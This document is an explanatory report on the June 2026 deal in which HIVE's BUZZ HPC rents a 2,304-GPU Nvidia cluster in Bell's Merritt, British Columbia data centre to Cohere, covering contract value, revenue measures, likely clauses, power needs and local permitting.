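# The HIVE, Bell and Cohere AI Computing Contract of June 2026

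## The companies and the basic terms

The Cohere contract is a three-year agreement, worth about US$220 million, to rent out computers for artificial intelligence in British Columbia, Canada. HIVE Digital Technologies announced it on 18 June 2026 in *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Closes USD $220 Million Sovereign AI GPU Contract* (2026). HIVE is a Vancouver company that mines Bitcoin, and its subsidiary BUZZ HPC (HPC stands for high-performance computing) signed the contract. BUZZ is to operate 2,304 Nvidia processors in Bell Canada's data centre in Merritt. Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models (programs trained on huge quantities of text to write and answer questions), is to run its models on them for corporate and government customers. The processors, with their racks, network and cooling, make up the Cohere cluster. In June HIVE expected the cluster to go live between late 2026 and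 early 2027.

### What each company supplies

The processors are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU does thousands of small calculations at once, while an ordinary processor works through a few demanding tasks in quick succession. Engineers first built GPUs to draw pictures on a screen, which requires much the same calculation for every pixel. Language models also require enormous amounts of this kind of arithmetic, and GPUs do the multiplication when a Cohere model drafts a sentence.

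BUZZ sells a GPU cloud, a service in which the provider owns and runs the GPUs and the customer rents their use. Cohere, for example, will run its models in Merritt on machines that HIVE bought. Colocation is a narrower service in which the customer rents space, power and cooling for its own machines in someone else's data centre, as when BUZZ puts HIVE's racks in Bell's building. The Cohere cluster involves both, so HIVE and Bell carry different risks. If newer chips make these GPUs hard to rent out after three years, HIVE bears the loss, while Bell can still let its building, with its power and cooling, to somebody else.

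HIVE was founded in 2017 and says it was among the first listed companies to mine digital assets with green energy. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers around the clock, competing to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and earn new coins. HIVE has data centres in Canada, Sweden and Paraguay. Renting out GPUs is still a small part of its business. In August 2026, HIVE reported quarterly revenue of $79.1 million, of which BUZZ brought in $7.1 million, or about 9 per cent, according to The Block's *Bitcoin miner HIVE inks five-year $350 million AI cloud contract* (2026).

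HIVE says that BUZZ has set up supercomputing systems in Canada and the Nordic countries since 2017. BUZZ rents out whole machines or slices of them, along with the scheduling software that spreads a large job over many GPUs. *Cohere turns to Bell's AI alliance for more Canadian compute capacity* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes BUZZ as a neocloud, the industry's word for a young company that specialises in renting out GPUs, unlike Google or Oracle, which sell computing of every kind. In Merritt, BUZZ keeps the hardware running and makes it usable for Cohere's models.

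Bell is Canada's largest communications company, by total revenue and customer connections combined, and it belongs to BCE Inc. Its part in the Cohere cluster is data centre capacity and connectivity, as Bell Canada (2026), in *Bell AI Fabric, Cohere, Hypertec and BUZZ HPC announce landmark deal*, set out on the day HIVE published its own release. Bell does this through Bell AI Fabric, which is a line of business more than a single network or building. Bell Canada divides it into four layers:

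- hardware, meaning the data centres and the fibre network that joins them
- software, including versions of Cohere's language models customised for Bell
- advice and technical services, under a Bell brand named Ateko
- applications for consumers and businesses

The Cohere contract draws mainly on the hardware layer. Bell also rents space to foreign companies. Hemmadi notes that CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company from New Jersey, is a tenant at Bell's new 300-megawatt site in Saskatchewan. Being part of Bell AI Fabric therefore does not by itself make a system Canadian.

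Cohere was founded in 2019 and has headquarters in Toronto and San Francisco. It sells to organisations, and much of its marketing emphasises security, since a bank or ministry can run Cohere's models on its own hardware and keep its data in-house. Cohere also sells North, a platform where a customer's staff can build AI agents, which are programs that carry out office tasks in several steps. The Government of Canada (2025), in *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, listed Bell, Oracle, Dell, the bank RBC, Fujitsu and SAP among Cohere's partners.

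Cohere has bought computing from several suppliers. Hemmadi reports that it historically used American providers such as Google and Oracle. In December 2024 the federal government awarded it C$240 million towards processing power from a data centre that CoreWeave set up in Cambridge, Ontario. Merritt is thus an addition to Cohere's supply, and Cohere's country manager for Canada, Michael Pelosi, described it as "another way to support customers in Canada". The government has since become a part-owner as well. On 29 October 2026 it announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion, as Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, reports. (The June releases give a similar number, about US$1.6 billion, for what Cohere had raised from earlier investors. It is a different sum in a different currency.)

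Hypertec, a Montreal company founded in 1984, builds the servers. HIVE has made it responsible for procurement, integration, installation, commissioning and support. Hypertec is an original equipment manufacturer, meaning it assembles finished machines around chips that another company designs.

Nvidia, the American chip designer, was not one of the four companies that announced the deal, but the deal uses its GPUs, its rack design and its technology for networking the racks. Each GB200 NVL72 rack is liquid-cooled and holds 72 Blackwell GPUs that work together as one machine, so 2,304 GPUs fill 32 racks. According to Hemmadi, Canadian companies control the facilities, network, infrastructure, software and models, while the chips come from the United States. The companies call the result sovereign AI, meaning AI whose computers, data and operation are under a country's own control, though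 people dispute what counts as control.

### How the companies count the money

Three measures recur in announcements of this kind, and each leaves something out.

Total contract value is all the revenue a contract is expected to bring over its term. For the three-year Cohere contract, it is about US$220 million. Total value grows with the length of the contract, so it is a poor way to compare contracts of different lengths. In August 2026 BUZZ signed a five-year agreement (the August contract) with a total value of about US$350 million. This total is more than 50% larger than the Cohere contract's, but the annual values are nearly equal, at about US$70 million for the August contract and US$73 million for the Cohere contract.

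Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is revenue expressed as a yearly rate. A business that takes in $1 million this month can report an ARR of $12 million, even if it has existed for only a month. Companies also apply the term to contracts whose machines are not yet running. In June, HIVE's chief executive, Aydin Kilic, put "realized" ARR at US$35 million and said the Cohere cluster would add about US$70 million of contracted ARR, for a total above US$100 million. By mid-August, The Block reports, the contracted figure was about $110 million. BUZZ's actual revenue in the quarter HIVE had just reported was $7.1 million, a yearly rate of $28.4 million, or about a quarter of the contracted figure.

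Even the part that Kilic described as realized was above that pace. This may be harmless, since a growing company can base ARR on its latest month, which would put it above the quarterly average. The Block reports that HIVE expects about $500,000 a day from its AI and high-performance computing business once the cluster for the August contract arrives in the fourth quarter. That is roughly $180 million a year, or the $110 million already under contract plus $70 million from the August contract. On that arithmetic, HIVE would reach the daily figure only if the Cohere cluster were running too.

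EBITDA margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, but before interest, tax and depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment wearing out. A hypothetical provider that receives $100 in rent for its GPUs and spends $30 on electricity, space and staff has an EBITDA margin of 70 per cent. This margin is a fair first measure of profit for an ordinary service business, but it flatters a GPU cloud because the largest expense is the GPUs themselves, and EBITDA excludes their depreciation. A GPU cloud can report a margin of 70 per cent and still lose money if its GPUs lose their value before the rent has paid for them.

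### The steps that led to the contract

Bell launched Bell AI Fabric on 28 May 2025. It promised more than 500 megawatts of hydro-powered computing capacity at six sites, beginning with a group of data centres in British Columbia (Bell Canada, 2025). Most of that capacity was to come from two sites, totalling more than 400 megawatts, that Bell described as in advanced planning. The other four sites had opening dates and totalled 66 megawatts: two of 7 megawatts, in Kamloops and Merritt, and two of 26 megawatts, both in Kamloops. The Merritt site was due to open by the end of 2025. Bell's first technology partner was Groq, an American designer of chips for inference, the work of running a model after it has been trained.

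Two months later, on 28 July 2025, Bell and Cohere announced a partnership. Bell became Cohere's preferred Canadian provider of AI infrastructure, and Cohere became Bell's preferred Canadian supplier of language models and agents. Cohere could still buy infrastructure elsewhere, because Bell was a preferred provider, not an exclusive one. Bell also agreed to use North among its own employees, which made each company a customer of the other. Bell would offer the full version of North to large companies and government departments, and a more basic version to smaller businesses later that year, according to iPhone in Canada's *Bell and Cohere Launch Secure Canadian AI Platform* (2025).

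The first BUZZ deployment with Bell followed in November 2025. By June 2026, Hemmadi reports, BUZZ had a partnership to run clusters at Bell sites in British Columbia and Manitoba and already occupied Bell's existing 6.5 megawatts in Merritt. The Cohere contract needs new space, and Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, told Hemmadi that the expansion would be similar in size to the current facility.

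On 25 February 2026, the hardware maker Hypertec announced a partnership that combined its Canadian-built systems with Bell's data centres (Hypertec, 2026). The two companies agreed only "to pursue opportunities", which commits neither to a purchase, but the Merritt cluster gave the partnership a large concrete order. Bell signed a similar partnership on 10 March with Coveo, whose software finds relevant material in an organisation's own data. Bell Canada's *Strategic sovereign AI partnership with Coveo to advance Canada’s digital leadership* (2026) lists federal and provincial governments and regulated industries as the intended customers. Bell also made an agreement with the electronics manufacturer Celestica, described in *Bell and Celestica collaborate to advance Canadian sovereign AI infrastructure*.

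These partnerships make up most of the Canadian Sovereign AI Alliance, which Hemmadi describes as a loose coalition, under Bell's lead, to sell technology that Canadians develop or control. Web Summit's *Owning the engine*, a summary of a talk that Bibic gave in 2026, assigns each member a part:

| Member | Contribution to the alliance |
|---|---|
| Bell AI Fabric | Infrastructure |
| Cohere | Large language models |
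| Coveo | Finding relevant data |
| ThinkOn | Cloud services |
| Celestica | Electronics engineering |
| Hypertec | AI servers |

BUZZ is not on that list, although Hemmadi's account implies that it belongs there. Membership in the alliance seems to matter less than the agreements between pairs of companies. Bibic told Hemmadi that Bell would choose members to suit each client, and Celestica, Coveo and ThinkOn have no part in the Merritt project, one of the alliance's first large projects.

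By the time the four companies announced the deal in June 2026, Bell had a standing agreement with each of the other three. Press coverage followed Bell's view. *Bell, Cohere sign deal to operate models using Bell AI Fabric infrastructure* (2026), a Canadian Press story carried by BNN Bloomberg, presented a deal between Bell and Cohere with support from two other companies. BUZZ was one of the two, and its parent company was paying for the GPUs.

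### Why a Bitcoin miner can do this

A Bitcoin miner already has large supplies of electricity, sites to use it on, and staff who keep thousands of hot machines running day and night. It usually lacks buildings of the right standard, AI customers, and capital, since GPUs cost far more than mining machines. The news site Mugglehead reported in August 2026 that HIVE has about 400 megawatts of Canadian capacity available for development into Tier III data centres, where engineers can service any part of the power or cooling without shutting the computers down. In Merritt the building is Bell's, so of these three advantages HIVE is relying mainly on its experience of running machines. The capital has to come from investors and lenders, and in October 2026 BUZZ secured a loan of about $129 million at a fixed 9 per cent, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Secures Approximately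 $129 Million at 9.0% Fixed-Rate Financing* (2026).

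## How to establish what was signed

BUZZ's lender presumably read the Cohere contract before agreeing to that loan. An outsider has to start from the two announcements of 18 June 2026, only one of which gives a figure for the deal.

### What each company announced

HIVE Digital Technologies gave the contract's value, its three-year term, the number of GPUs and the expected start. It also said it would pay with part of the US$115 million it had raised in April by selling convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. Bell Canada described what each of the four companies would supply, but gave no value, term, GPU count or date.

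The difference is probably due to the companies' sizes. At about US$73 million a year, the contract equals nearly a quarter of HIVE's revenue at its mid-2026 pace, while for Bell it is minor. HIVE was also selling new shares gradually on the stock market. *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Borrows $129 Million Against a $225 Million AI Contract* (Sterling, 2026) reports that these sales raised about $31.1 million in the quarter to 30 June. HIVE designated its June announcement as part of its share prospectus, which it had amended two days earlier. It therefore had a motive to make the contract sound impressive, but also a legal reason to state facts such as the GPU count correctly, because investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus.

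HIVE's sentence about funding is easy to misread. On an earnings call at the start of June, HIVE Digital Technologies said it planned to use the notes for a down payment of about 20 per cent on each large cluster and borrow the rest from a lender. The October loan fits that plan. But BeBeez's *Buzz HPC signs $220m cloud deal with Bell AI and Cohere* (2026), a repost from the trade site Data Center Dynamics, reported that the notes had paid for the GPUs.

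### Who owes what to whom

The headline of HIVE's release describes a contract "with Bell AI Fabric for Cohere Inc." In the body, HIVE says that BUZZ "has executed a three-year GPU cloud contract" but does not name the other party. Bell's Mirko Bibic told Hemmadi that Cohere is the customer. In August, HIVE's Aydin Kilic still described an agreement "with Bell AI Fabric supporting Cohere", as quoted in Pulse 2.0's *HIVE Digital Technologies Reveals $110 Million Of Active And Contracted GPU Cloud*.

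These accounts are compatible if "customer" means the company that will use the machines. Cohere might then pay Bell, which pays BUZZ, or it might pay BUZZ directly, and BUZZ pays Bell for space. If Cohere stopped paying, the first loss would fall on Bell if Bell owes BUZZ the money, or on HIVE if Cohere owes it.

HIVE's wording is the best evidence of who signed, since its own subsidiary is one of the signatories and HIVE used the same description two months later. Bell AI Fabric is a line of business, so the legal party would presumably be Bell Canada or an affiliate. Even if Bell signed, HIVE could still bear the loss if Cohere didn't pay, because some resale contracts require the middleman to pay only once the end customer has paid.

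Several things suggest that Cohere's payments directly affect BUZZ's revenue. On the June call, Kilic described how the partnership with Bell generally works. When BUZZ has its own client in a Bell building, it pays Bell a colocation fee, which he put at 20 per cent below market. When Bell brings the customer, Bell gets a share of the revenue, "I think 5% roughly". BUZZ earns the revenue in both cases. Cohere also rents GPUs directly from other providers. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* describes a five-year agreement from October 2026.

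The 9 per cent interest rate on BUZZ's loan is a weaker clue to who pays. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Lambda, another GPU cloud company, borrowed at 6.78 per cent in October against contracts with two investment-grade customers, whose debts rating agencies consider likely to be repaid. A lender that could count on Bell's credit might have charged BUZZ less. But Lambda's loan was about eight times as large, so the difference in rates may have little to do with who pays.

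Kilic's general terms also leave Bell's income from the Cohere contract uncertain. Bell and Cohere were partners before this deal, so Bell may well count as having brought the customer. At five per cent of US$220 million, Bell would receive US$11 million over three years. On the same call, Kilic used an electricity price of 5 cents to illustrate mining costs. At that price per kilowatt-hour, a 6.5-megawatt site running at full load for three years would use about US$8.5 million of electricity, leaving Bell very little for the building, cooling and staff. Bell therefore probably collects rent as well, or charges for power separately. Kilic did count colocation among BUZZ's operating costs for an earlier cluster at Bell's Winnipeg site.

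In the list of flows below, "known" means one of the companies has stated it publicly, and "undisclosed" means neither June announcement contains it.

- Hypertec supplies and installs the machines, and HIVE pays for them: known.
- Bell provides space and connectivity in Merritt: known.
- BUZZ pays Bell for space and power: inferred from the partnership's general terms. The amount is undisclosed.
- Bell takes a share of the revenue: undisclosed for this contract.
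- BUZZ runs the GPU cloud and Cohere uses it: known.
- Cohere pays for that use: inferred from Bibic's remark. Whether it pays BUZZ or Bell is undisclosed.
- BUZZ receives about US$220 million over three years: known, as HIVE's expectation. Whether HIVE counts this before or after Bell's share is undisclosed.
- BUZZ Alpha Cloud, the subsidiary that holds the GPUs, repays the lender from contract revenue: known. BUZZ HPC signed the contract, so it must pass on either the contract or the money: inferred.

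Anyone looking for firmer answers can search HIVE's filings for free on SEDAR+ in Canada and EDGAR in the United States. Canadian rules require companies to file material contracts, but they exempt many made in the ordinary course of business and let companies black out sensitive terms. Once the cluster is running, HIVE's annual accounts are also worth checking. Accounting rules require a company to report when one customer supplies 10 per cent or more of its revenue. At US$73 million a year, this customer should pass that mark, though HIVE would not have to name it.

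Readers can also use written disclosures to correct what executives say. Kilic told investors in June that Bell had chosen BUZZ "exclusively" to operate its GPU clusters. Medici List, an automated summary of HIVE's disclosures, describes an August 2025 agreement that made BUZZ a *preferred* provider, which would leave Bell free to use others.

### Why the reported figures differ

HIVE has given slightly different numbers for the same contract at different times:

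| Date (2026) | Total contract value | Added annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Start of June, before signing | Not given | About $65 million |
| 18 June | About $220 million | About $70 million |
| August | About $225 million | $75 million |
| October | $225 million | Not restated |

The $65 million comes from Kilic's remark that one of two planned deals would lift ARR from $35 million to $100 million. He was probably rounding to a memorable total.

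HIVE explained the rise from $220 million to $225 million in a footnote to its October release. Sterling reports that the lower figure included only revenue from GPU computing, while the higher one adds connectivity and storage, so the contract may not have grown between June and August. The footnote is also weak evidence that Cohere, rather than Bell, pays BUZZ, because Bell provides connectivity in Merritt and would have little reason to buy it back. However, "connectivity" might also mean links inside the cluster.

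The June figures do not quite match, since three years at $70 million would bring in only $210 million. HIVE called both numbers approximate, and rounding could explain a gap of 4 or 5 per cent. The August figures match exactly, since $225 million over three years is $75 million a year. The better yearly estimate for the GPU rental alone is $73 million.

HIVE's total for the year offers another check. In October Kilic said that HIVE had signed $600 million of GPU cloud contracts during the year, across three deals. The Cohere and August contracts together come to about $575 million. The third deal is probably the two-year contract for 504 GPUs in Winnipeg, which Kilic valued at $30 million. That would bring the total to about $605 million, which is close enough to match Kilic's rounded figure.

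Confusing currencies causes larger errors. BeBeez gives the value as $220 million in the headline and £220 million in the text. The pound figure would overstate the contract by roughly a third, and it is a mistake, since HIVE announced the value in US dollars. Canadian dollars are more likely to cause confusion because Canadian newspapers often write them with a bare dollar sign. The published transcript of HIVE's June call switches between US and Canadian dollars, giving the same revenue target as $200 million in one place and 200 million Canadian dollars in another.

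### From memorandum to contract

At the start of June, BUZZ did not yet have a contract for this cluster. Kilic told investors BUZZ had signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) for 2,304 GB200 GPUs and another for 2,088 GB300 GPUs. An MOU records what two parties intend to agree, and either can usually withdraw. He said BUZZ had the data centre space and was finalising the financing, and that HIVE would announce contract values once it had "the definitives", meaning the binding agreements.

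Much of the preparation was already done. TheEnergyMag's *HIVE Signs $220M AI Cloud Deal With Bell, Cohere* reports that Bell said in March that BUZZ had secured 6.5 megawatts at Merritt. HIVE had sold its notes in April with both clusters in mind. On 18 June HIVE used the word "executed", which in a legal context means signed and in force. Neither company gave the signing date. A draft left in the code of Bell's web page is dated 16 June, so the companies were preparing to announce the deal about two weeks after Kilic called it an MOU.

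The other MOU became the August contract. On the June call Kilic had spoken of terms of three or four years, but the contract has a five-year term. At least in these two cases, an MOU from HIVE has been a fair guide to whether a deal will follow, but a less reliable guide to its terms.

### The clauses that decide what the contract is worth

A total contract value is the amount the customer will pay if it stays for the full term at the full price. Clauses on payment, deposits, termination, delay, uptime and renewal determine whether it has to, and neither June announcement includes any of them. The only commercial terms HIVE made public are the price and the three-year length.

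The most important term is take-or-pay, a promise to pay for reserved capacity whether or not the customer uses it. If Cohere needed only half of the GPUs for a year, BUZZ would still receive about $73 million under take-or-pay. If Cohere paid only for the hours it used, BUZZ would receive about half of that but still owe the same loan payments and probably much the same rent.

The Cohere contract probably has a clause of this kind. Kilic calls HIVE's three deals "off-take contracts", a term from mining and energy for a commitment to buy a producer's output in advance. The loan also suggests such a clause, because a lender that advances about four-fifths of the hardware's price against one contract has good reason to insist on fixed payments. However, HIVE listed "anticipated utilization" in June among the things it could not guarantee, and utilisation should not affect revenue under a strict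 take-or-pay contract. That warning may well concern the rest of BUZZ's business. At the end of April, BUZZ was renting out about 5,000 GPUs on demand and only about 360 on fixed terms, according to Medici List.

A deposit or prepayment would reduce what HIVE has to borrow and partly protect it if the customer defaulted. A deposit of even one month's rent would be about $6 million. In Sterling's account, the loan and HIVE's notes cover the whole $165 million price of the cluster, so the customer probably made no large prepayment towards the hardware.

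Termination clauses set out when a party may leave and what leaving costs. If the customer left halfway through without a penalty, BUZZ would have collected about $110 million, well short of what the cluster cost. An exit fee equal to the remaining payments would remove most of that risk, if the customer could pay it.

A clause on late delivery determines who pays for a delay. BUZZ's earlier 504-GPU cluster at a Bell site slipped from March to May 2026, and HIVE Digital Technologies blamed the delay for a slight dip in its computing revenue that quarter, to $4.6 million. Each month of delay to the Cohere cluster would hold back about $6 million. BUZZ would still earn that money at the end of the term if the three years begin when the customer accepts the machines, but would lose it if the contract has a fixed end date. The customer may also have a right to compensation, or to cancel after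 a long enough delay.

Uptime guarantees usually come in a service-level agreement, which promises the machines will be available for a stated share of the time and gives the customer credits when they are not. A 99 per cent guarantee, for example, allows about seven hours of downtime a month. Kilic said that BUZZ signed such an agreement for the Winnipeg cluster, and Cohere is unlikely to have accepted less. The details can be expensive for BUZZ. Since each rack's 72 GPUs work as one machine, the contract has to define whether a single failed GPU counts as one outage or as 72. And if Bell's power or cooling fails, BUZZ may owe its customer credits even if Bell owes BUZZ nothing.

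Renewal terms matter because the loan also runs for three years, after which HIVE owns the GPUs debt-free and rent would be largely profit. If the customer could renew at a low fixed price, it would get much of that benefit. Without a renewal clause, BUZZ would have to look for a new customer for three-year-old chips. Cohere accepted five years with Boost Run, so it does not always insist on short terms.

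### What the forward-looking statements warn of

Both June announcements end with a long caution about forward-looking statements. US and Canadian securities laws give companies some protection when a forecast fails, as long as they identified it as a forecast and warned of what could make it wrong. The protection does not cover false statements about the present.

HIVE's announcement contains both statements of fact and forward-looking statements. HIVE states as fact that BUZZ has signed a three-year contract. It lists the deployment schedule and projected ARR as forward-looking, and these include the start date and the $70 million a year. The $220 million price in the contract is a fact, but collecting all of it lies in the future.

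HIVE's list of risks includes late delivery or commissioning of equipment, changes in customer demand, rising power costs, pressure on prices, trouble raising capital, and "counterparty credit risk", the risk that those who owe BUZZ money will not pay. Bell Canada focuses on whether the computing infrastructure will be available and perform well, and whether Canadian companies and governments will want it. Lawyers reuse much of this language from one release to the next, so listing a risk does not mean the company thinks it is likely. In October HIVE added a more specific warning that its GPUs might lose their usefulness or resale value faster than it expects.

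Both companies also disclaim any duty to update their forecasts unless the law requires it. The start date in the June announcement is therefore what HIVE expected on 18 June, and the lack of a later update would not confirm that date.

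## How to check that the cluster can be built and switched on

HIVE Digital Technologies says the Cohere cluster follows Nvidia's reference architecture, a set of published plans for large systems. Those plans group GB200 racks in blocks of eight, so the cluster's 32 racks make up four standard blocks. Other companies had been installing GB200 racks for more than a year when BUZZ signed, so the design carries little risk. The power supply and the building in Merritt are less certain.

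### What a rack contains

The "GB" in GB200 stands for Grace Blackwell. Grace, Nvidia's general-purpose processor, prepares data and assigns work to the Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia joins one Grace and two Blackwells into a GB200 "superchip", and a rack holds 36 of these in 18 trays. By Nvidia's specifications, the rack's 72 GPUs have up to 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, or about 186 gigabytes each. The Grace processors have up to another 17 terabytes of slower memory.

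Nine more trays hold switches for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. NVLink lets each GPU exchange 1.8 terabytes of data per second with the others in its rack, counting both directions. Between racks, data travels over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. In the usual GB200 design, InfiniBand gives each GPU 400 gigabits per second each way, or 0.1 terabytes per second counting both directions. Because this is 18 times slower than NVLink, engineers try to keep the GPUs that exchange the most data in the same rack.

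Cohere's Command A, released in March 2025, gives an idea of what a rack can hold. It has 111 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up 222 gigabytes, which is too much for one GPU but fits easily on two, so a rack could run 36 copies. At one byte each, which can slightly reduce accuracy, they take up 111 gigabytes and fit on one GPU, leaving about 75 gigabytes for the text of users' conversations. The rack could then run 72 copies, and the whole cluster 2,304.

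Cohere advertises that Command A runs on two older-generation GPUs, so the model gains little from a rack that links 72 GPUs. The linked rack matters more for training and for much larger models. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need six of the rack's GPUs just to hold its parameters.

Packing so many GPUs together concentrates their heat. HPE, which sells the same rack, rates it at about 132 kilowatts, of which liquid removes 115 and air removes 17. Cooling the whole rack with air would be impractical, because removing 115 kilowatts with air that warms by 10 degrees takes about 9.5 cubic metres of air a second through one cabinet. Less than three litres of water a second can remove the same heat. Pumps push coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips, a heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's own circuit, and equipment outdoors releases it. Mugglehead's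 *HIVE lands USD$350M GPU cloud contract as AI business expands* (2026) describes the Merritt system as a closed loop, meaning that the same liquid keeps circulating and the site does not use up water as it runs.

### Whether Merritt has enough power

The 6.5 megawatts that BUZZ secured in Merritt are gross capacity. In a footnote to its March announcement, Bell Canada (2026) put the critical IT power, which is the part the computers may draw, at 5 megawatts. The remaining 1.5 megawatts are for cooling and for losses in the electrical equipment. The two numbers are easy to confuse. The Energy Mag's *Bell and HIVE Launch Merritt AI Facility, Formalizing 16.6 MW Canadian Expansion* treated 6.5 megawatts as an update to an earlier projection of 5, but both figures probably describe the same capacity. (The 16.6 megawatts in that headline cover more than Merritt, since BUZZ also has machines in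 Manitoba.)

BUZZ also has to power the machines for the August contract in Merritt. Mugglehead and W.Media's *HIVE’s BUZZ HPC secures five-year, US$ 350 million AI infrastructure deal* (2026) both report 2,016 GPUs for that cluster, which makes 28 racks. That is slightly fewer than the 2,088 GPUs, or 29 racks, that Kilic gave in June, but these are GB300 racks, a later version that draws a little more power.

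The estimate below uses 120 to 132 kilowatts for each GB200 rack and 132 to 140 for each GB300 rack, in line with what Nvidia and server makers quote. It adds an assumed 8 to 10 per cent for network switches, storage and control machines, then multiplies the result by 1.3 for cooling and losses, which is the ratio between Bell's two figures for the site.

| Power in megawatts | Cohere cluster, 32 racks | August contract, 28 racks | Both |
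|---|---|---|---|
| Racks alone | 3.8–4.2 | 3.7–3.9 | 7.5–8.1 |
| With network and storage | 4.1–4.6 | 4.0–4.3 | 8.1–8.9 |
| With cooling and losses | 5.4–6.0 | 5.2–5.6 | 10.6–11.6 |

Either cluster alone fits within 5 megawatts for computing and 6.5 megawatts in total, but both together do not. They would both fit if Bell added a second hall of the same size, bringing the total to about 13 megawatts. A 29th rack for the August contract would make little difference.

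HIVE's own planning figures imply a higher power demand than the rack ratings do. Its executive chairman, Frank Holmes, said in August that 400 megawatts could support more than 120,000 GPUs, or up to 3.3 kilowatts each. Basis Desk's *HIVE Eyes $45M Annual Revenue from Sweden AI Data Center* (2026) reports a plan for 10,000 GB300 GPUs at a 32-megawatt site in Boden, or 3.2 kilowatts each. At that rate the Cohere cluster would need 7.4 megawatts, more than the existing hall has. The rack ratings are better evidence for this cluster, because ratios for whole sites usually include spare capacity and Holmes was looking two years ahead, when GPUs may draw more. But the rack ratings still leave only 0.4 to 0.9 megawatts of spare power for computing, so BUZZ could not add many machines to the same hall later.

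HIVE also describes its AI data centres as having "ultra-low" power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site uses divided by the power its computers use. The lowest possible PUE is 1.0. Bell's figures give 1.3, which isn't especially low for a new liquid-cooled building. But Bell has to size the equipment for the hottest afternoon of the year, and summers in Merritt are hot and dry, so the average over a year should be lower.

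### Which hall each cluster will use

Bell's plan of May 2025 gave Merritt 7 megawatts, and BUZZ's 6.5 megawatts take up nearly all of that. A second cluster therefore needs more electricity as well as more floor space. In March, Bell gave BUZZ only an option on additional power that "may become available over time". By June, Kilic was counting on space for both clusters, and Bibic was counting on an expansion that would roughly double the site. Bell had presumably found the power by then, or was at least confident that it would.

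Hemmadi reported in June that BUZZ already occupied the existing 6.5 megawatts, which seems to contradict this. If other machines had filled that hall, the site would need a third hall. But BUZZ's revenue suggests the hall was reserved but mostly empty. Each of the two contracts would nearly fill a hall and bring in at least $70 million a year, while all of BUZZ's live business was earning revenue at a rate of about $35 million a year in August. Mugglehead also reports that HIVE attributed its growth that quarter to a cluster in Manitoba.

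The most likely arrangement puts the August contract's machines in the existing hall and Cohere's in the expansion. HIVE's dates fit this, because it expected the August contract's equipment to arrive and enter service in the fourth quarter of 2026 but allowed until early 2027 for the Cohere cluster, which it had signed for two months earlier. BUZZ could also swap them, since the racks have similar needs, and then Cohere would not have to wait for a new building.

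If Cohere does have to wait, the first building is a fair guide to how long. Bell originally expected to open it by the end of 2025, according to Cartt.ca. In late March 2026, Bell was still promising to open it within weeks, and Connect CRE's *Bell, Cohere, Hypertec, Buzz Partnering on Merritt Data Centre Buildout* reports that it opened in the spring. It therefore opened at least three months late, and ten to twelve months after the public announcement. The same interval from June 2026 would end between April and June 2027. Bell may well be quicker the second time, because it already has the site and a working design, and it may have started before it announced the deal. Even so, HIVE's target leaves little room for a similar delay.

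### Electricity rules, hydropower and local consent

British Columbia rations electricity for new data centres. In October 2025 the province announced a competition for grid connections, offering 300 megawatts for AI and 100 megawatts for other data centres every two years. It also said it would permanently ban new connections for cryptocurrency mining. HIVE could not count on power for a new Bitcoin mine in Merritt, but a hall of GPUs for Cohere falls under the more lenient rules for data centres.

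Bell had announced the first Merritt building five months before those rules, so they probably did not affect it. It is less clear whether they affect the expansion. If the expansion uses spare capacity in a connection that Bell already had, the competition would not matter. If it needs a new or larger connection, Bell may have to bid against other companies, and a contract with Cohere would not guarantee that it wins. At 6.5 megawatts, the expansion would take only about 2 per cent of the AI allotment. The date and size of Bell's agreement with BC Hydro, the province's public utility, would show which case applies, and anyone with access to Bell's managers could ask for them.

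The "renewable" claim is broadly true for Merritt because BC Hydro's supply comes overwhelmingly from hydroelectric dams. However, the site takes power from the general grid, and in dry years the province imports a lot of electricity, some of it from gas-fired plants in neighbouring markets. After the 2023 drought, the province imported more than it exported. Data centres also usually keep diesel generators for power cuts, although these run for only a few hours in a normal year.

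Renewable power is also limited, and other people want it. At full load, the 6.5-megawatt expansion would use about 57 gigawatt-hours a year, enough for more than 5,000 average homes in British Columbia. Merritt has about 7,000 people, so the expansion alone could use more electricity than all the city's homes.

The local government has been friendly to the project, whose first building is near the municipal airport. CFJC Today's *Bell Canada nearly ready to flip the switch* (2026) quotes Mayor Mike Goetz calling the project a "forward-looking investment in Merritt's future". He credited the city's clean energy, affordable land and central location. A city's formal powers over such a project concern zoning and building permits, which are unlikely to delay an extension if the mayor supports it. Flooding deserves more attention, because the Coldwater River flooded Merritt in November 2021 and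 the city ordered everyone to leave. A careful lender would check the site's flood map as well as its wiring.

Several First Nations live around Merritt, including the Upper Nicola Band. Bell has published an interview with the band's chief, Daniel Manuel, about how building an AI data centre can fit with Indigenous stewardship and community consensus. The interview is modest evidence of consent, because Bell's summary does not name a site and Bell has an interest in showing support. An agreement on jobs, revenue or part-ownership would be much stronger evidence.

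Canadian governments have a legal duty to consult First Nations before making decisions that may affect their rights. British Columbia's Court of Appeal ruled in 2012 that municipalities do not have this duty, so a building permit from the city would not normally trigger it. A decision by the province or BC Hydro could trigger it, particularly if the expansion needed a new power line across land that a First Nation claims.

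### From an empty hall to the first bill

Each stage of the work depends on the one before it. Different companies lead different stages, and only some stages are visible to outsiders.

Bell has to finish the hall, connect it to the grid and test it before any GPUs arrive. To test it, engineers plug in large electric heaters in place of computers, run them at full power and then cut the grid supply to see whether the backup takes over. Heavy electrical equipment usually causes the delays, since transformers and switchgear can take a year or more to arrive. The main sign of a delay visible from outside is a change in wording, such as giving a season instead of a specific opening date.

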